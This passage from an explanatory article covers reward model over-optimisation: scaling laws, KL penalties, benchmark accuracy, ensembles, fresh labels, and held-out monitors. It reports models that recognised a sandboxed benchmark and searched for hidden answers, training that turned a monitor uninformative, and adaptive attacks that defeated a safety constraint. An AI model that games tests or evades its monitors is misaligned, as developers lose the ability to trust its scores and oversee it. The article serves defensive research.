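| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

True reward peaks at about 0.83 near n = 43, falls to about 0.66 by n = 1,000, and has lost most of its gain at n = 60,000. The proxy score rises throughout the table because an additional candidate can raise the highest score but never lower it, so a developer who looks only at that score sees steady progress.

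Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The constant b fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the reward peaked. In the best-of-n formula, halving b doubles both the peak reward and the value of d at which it occurs. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter language model with one of 6 billion parameters did not make over-optimisation noticeably worse.

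Reinforcement learning peaked at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, but it also needs a larger divergence to achieve the same improvement, so the difference doesn't make it safer. A KL limit that suits one method may therefore be wrong for the other.

The design leaves out two problems. The gold model stands in for people, so the experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model's labels, not how far those labels depart from real harm. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately, and warned that the laws might not hold for stronger ones. Gui reports that some current models recognise that they are in a sandboxed benchmark and look for the hidden answer anyway, which makes the warning more pressing.

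### More data raises the limit slowly

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in training methods that use preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits the results from these methods. The study measured true quality as the share of comparisons an answer won with GPT-4 as the judge.

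Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that no method of optimisation can achieve an average gain greater than

σ √(2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) })

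where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If pM is 1,000, the logarithm is about 7.6, and allowing a KL divergence above 7.6 cannot raise the limit any further. Beyond that point, the data no longer contain enough information to tell the best answers apart.

The team tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log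 M) by only about 40%.

The bound is an upper limit, so by itself it doesn't predict that quality will fall rather than level off. The experiments also selected or reweighted answers that an unchanged model had already written. The researchers leave tests with human preferences and real training runs to future work.

### When a KL penalty cannot help

Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward during training to keep the model close to its original behaviour. This assumes that the model would have to move far from that behaviour to reach large errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the assumption fails for some kinds of error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

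The result depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Suppose a model raises its average score by about 10 by giving answers that the reward model hugely overrates. It could do this with answers that score 1,000 in 1% of cases, or with answers that score a million in one case in 100,000. The next table compares the KL divergence for an invented heavy tail, where the original chance of a score above x is 1/x², with that for a light tail, where it is e^(−x).

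| Overrated score | Share of answers | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

When the reward distribution has a light tail, any large gain in average reward requires a large change in the model's behaviour, which a KL penalty can discourage. When the tail is heavy, the model can achieve the same gain with a smaller change by shifting probability to more extreme answers. The average reward can then be arbitrarily high while the KL divergence is close to zero. In nearly every case the model still behaves as it did before training, so it is no more useful.

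Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty can make true quality as high as desired if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. Gao and colleagues' results suggest the same, because true quality fell in their experiments.

To find out which case applies, the team examined two open reward models with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. The researchers then searched for text that the larger model would overrate. If a language model used the best text they found in 1% of its answers, the KL divergence would be about 13, but the average reward would rise by less than 0.03. For these models, a KL penalty would stop that exploit. The team tested only two small, older models and measured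 the scores instead of the errors, so the question remains open for the reward models that companies use now.

The theorem also proves only that a model with enormous reward and almost no KL divergence exists in the heavy-tailed case. Training may never find it. A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward, but that doesn't prevent reward hacking. The reward from a pass-or-fail coding test is already capped, and Gui's models looked for shortcuts on that kind of task.

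### What an accuracy score predicts

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this accuracy predicts results after optimisation. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts. Most have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25% on those. The best reward model scored 84% overall and 97% on the safety questions.

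For best-of-n sampling, benchmark accuracy predicted answer quality well. The team used 113 reward models to choose among 16 candidate answers to questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of its chosen answers was 0.87. But choosing among 16 answers is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 1.8. In the worked example above, true reward would still be rising at that divergence.

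The results were different when Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model against 17 of the reward models. Apart from the weakest, reward models with benchmark scores between 50% and 69% led to similar results. Some of the highest-scoring ones led to poor results, and the strongest predictor of this was whether the reward model came from a different base model than the language model being trained. A reward model can apparently be accurate on a benchmark's answers but not on the answers that a particular language model produces as it learns. Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

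*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, found even weaker correlations between reward models' rankings on a benchmark and their rankings after optimisation. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. For its own benchmark, the correlation was 0.26 with best-of-n sampling and 0.37 with reinforcement learning. For two older benchmarks, it was between 0.03 and 0.14.

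The gap may be even wider for a safety constraint. After optimisation, Malik and colleagues tested only ability, so they never compared a reward model's 97% score on safety questions with the harm that a model trained with it would cause.

### Limiting the optimisation

The simplest defence is to stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect. At a given distance from the original model, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

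The proxy score does not show when quality peaks, so to know when to stop, a developer needs an independent measure, such as human ratings of a few hundred answers at regular intervals. Without one, stopping too early is safer than stopping too late. In the worked example, stopping at n = 10 gives up less than a tenth of the possible gain, while continuing to n = 1,000 gives up about a fifth and makes further losses likely.

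A rule of thumb based on the result from Aouad and colleagues is to let the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. We can't calculate the limit itself from this result, because nobody knows p for a real set of prompts.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Another defence is to discount high scores that only one reward model gives. The developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons with different random starting weights, then uses the lowest of their scores, or the average minus a penalty for how much the scores differ. Suppose three reward models give one answer 2.0, 1.8 and 2.1, and another answer 4.5, 1.0 and 0.9. The second answer has the higher average (2.13 against 1.97) because of the single 4.5. Using the lowest score instead ranks the first answer higher (1.8 against 0.9).

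Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that a model optimised against the ordinary best-fitting reward can fail where one optimised against a pessimistic reward succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the right kinds of answers. They also cite experiments in which ensembles and pessimistic scores reduced over-optimisation. In one of these, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

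Ensembles fail when all their members make the same mistake, as the predictors did on the slippery patch. Reward models trained on the same comparisons will share any error in the labels, and will probably rely on many of the same cues that accompany good answers. If every member scores longer answers higher, the lowest score still rises with length. Using the lowest score also penalises good but unusual answers when the members' scores for them differ.

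### Fresh labels on the optimised answers

A more direct remedy is to train the model for a while, collect new labels on its current answers, and retrain the reward model before continuing. If the model has learned to give answers that the reward model overrates, the new labels can correct the error.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer divides the same total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an additional gain of

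b d log k

With illustrative values of a = 1, b = 0.3 and d = 10, one stage yields 3.1 and three stages yield 6.4. This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that distances add across stages. It can't hold for very large k, because the predicted gain would grow without limit. Fresh labels don't reduce ordinary noise in the scores, which affects a but not b.

Experiments suggest the real benefit is smaller. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining on new feedback slowed over-optimisation, but each round helped less than the one before.

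*Safe RLHF* used this method over three rounds. In each round, Dai and colleagues collected labels on the current model's answers and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. The cost model separated safe from harmful answers with 96% accuracy in the first round, but only 85% and 86% in the next two, probably because the obvious cases had disappeared, leaving answers closer to the boundary and prompts designed to cause trouble. Testing the first cost model on the second round's answers would show how much of the decline came from optimisation. The rounds changed the prompts, the labels and the language model together, so the fall in harmful answers to 2.5% can't be credited to the fresh labels alone.

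This defence depends on the people or instruments that supply the labels. Annotators in the study agreed about safety only 67% of the time. If they consistently miss a kind of harm, new labels will repeat the mistake, and the optimised model may produce more of that harm with each round.

### Monitors kept out of training

A developer can also keep one monitor out of training and use it only to check the result. The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiment had this role, and it revealed the fall in quality because the language model was never trained to score well on it. Training against a monitor can make it uninformative, as happened to the frozen probe that stopped flagging harmful answers.

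Keeping a monitor separate from training requires more than leaving it out of the reward. If a team trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms, this is best-of-10 sampling against the monitor. Repeatedly adjusting the training data until the alarms stop has a similar effect. This pressure is much weaker than reinforcement learning, but it adds up over many releases. A team can reduce it by reserving a second monitor for the final decision, ideally one trained on different labels, since a monitor trained on the reward model's data may miss the same harms.

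Developers still need to monitor models after closing a loophole. Gui's environment contained no answers, but records of the models' actions show that they searched for them. A developer who looked only at the final score would have missed this. In an environment with weaker protections, the same behaviour could expose other people's files or passwords.

Secrecy during training also doesn't protect the finished system from users who attack it. Tran and colleagues' constraint on Gemma-2-9B's activations let through no harmful answers on fixed tests, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 53% of the time on average. A fixed test measures how a constraint performs against known inputs, so a developer who expects attackers has to pay people to keep looking for new attacks.
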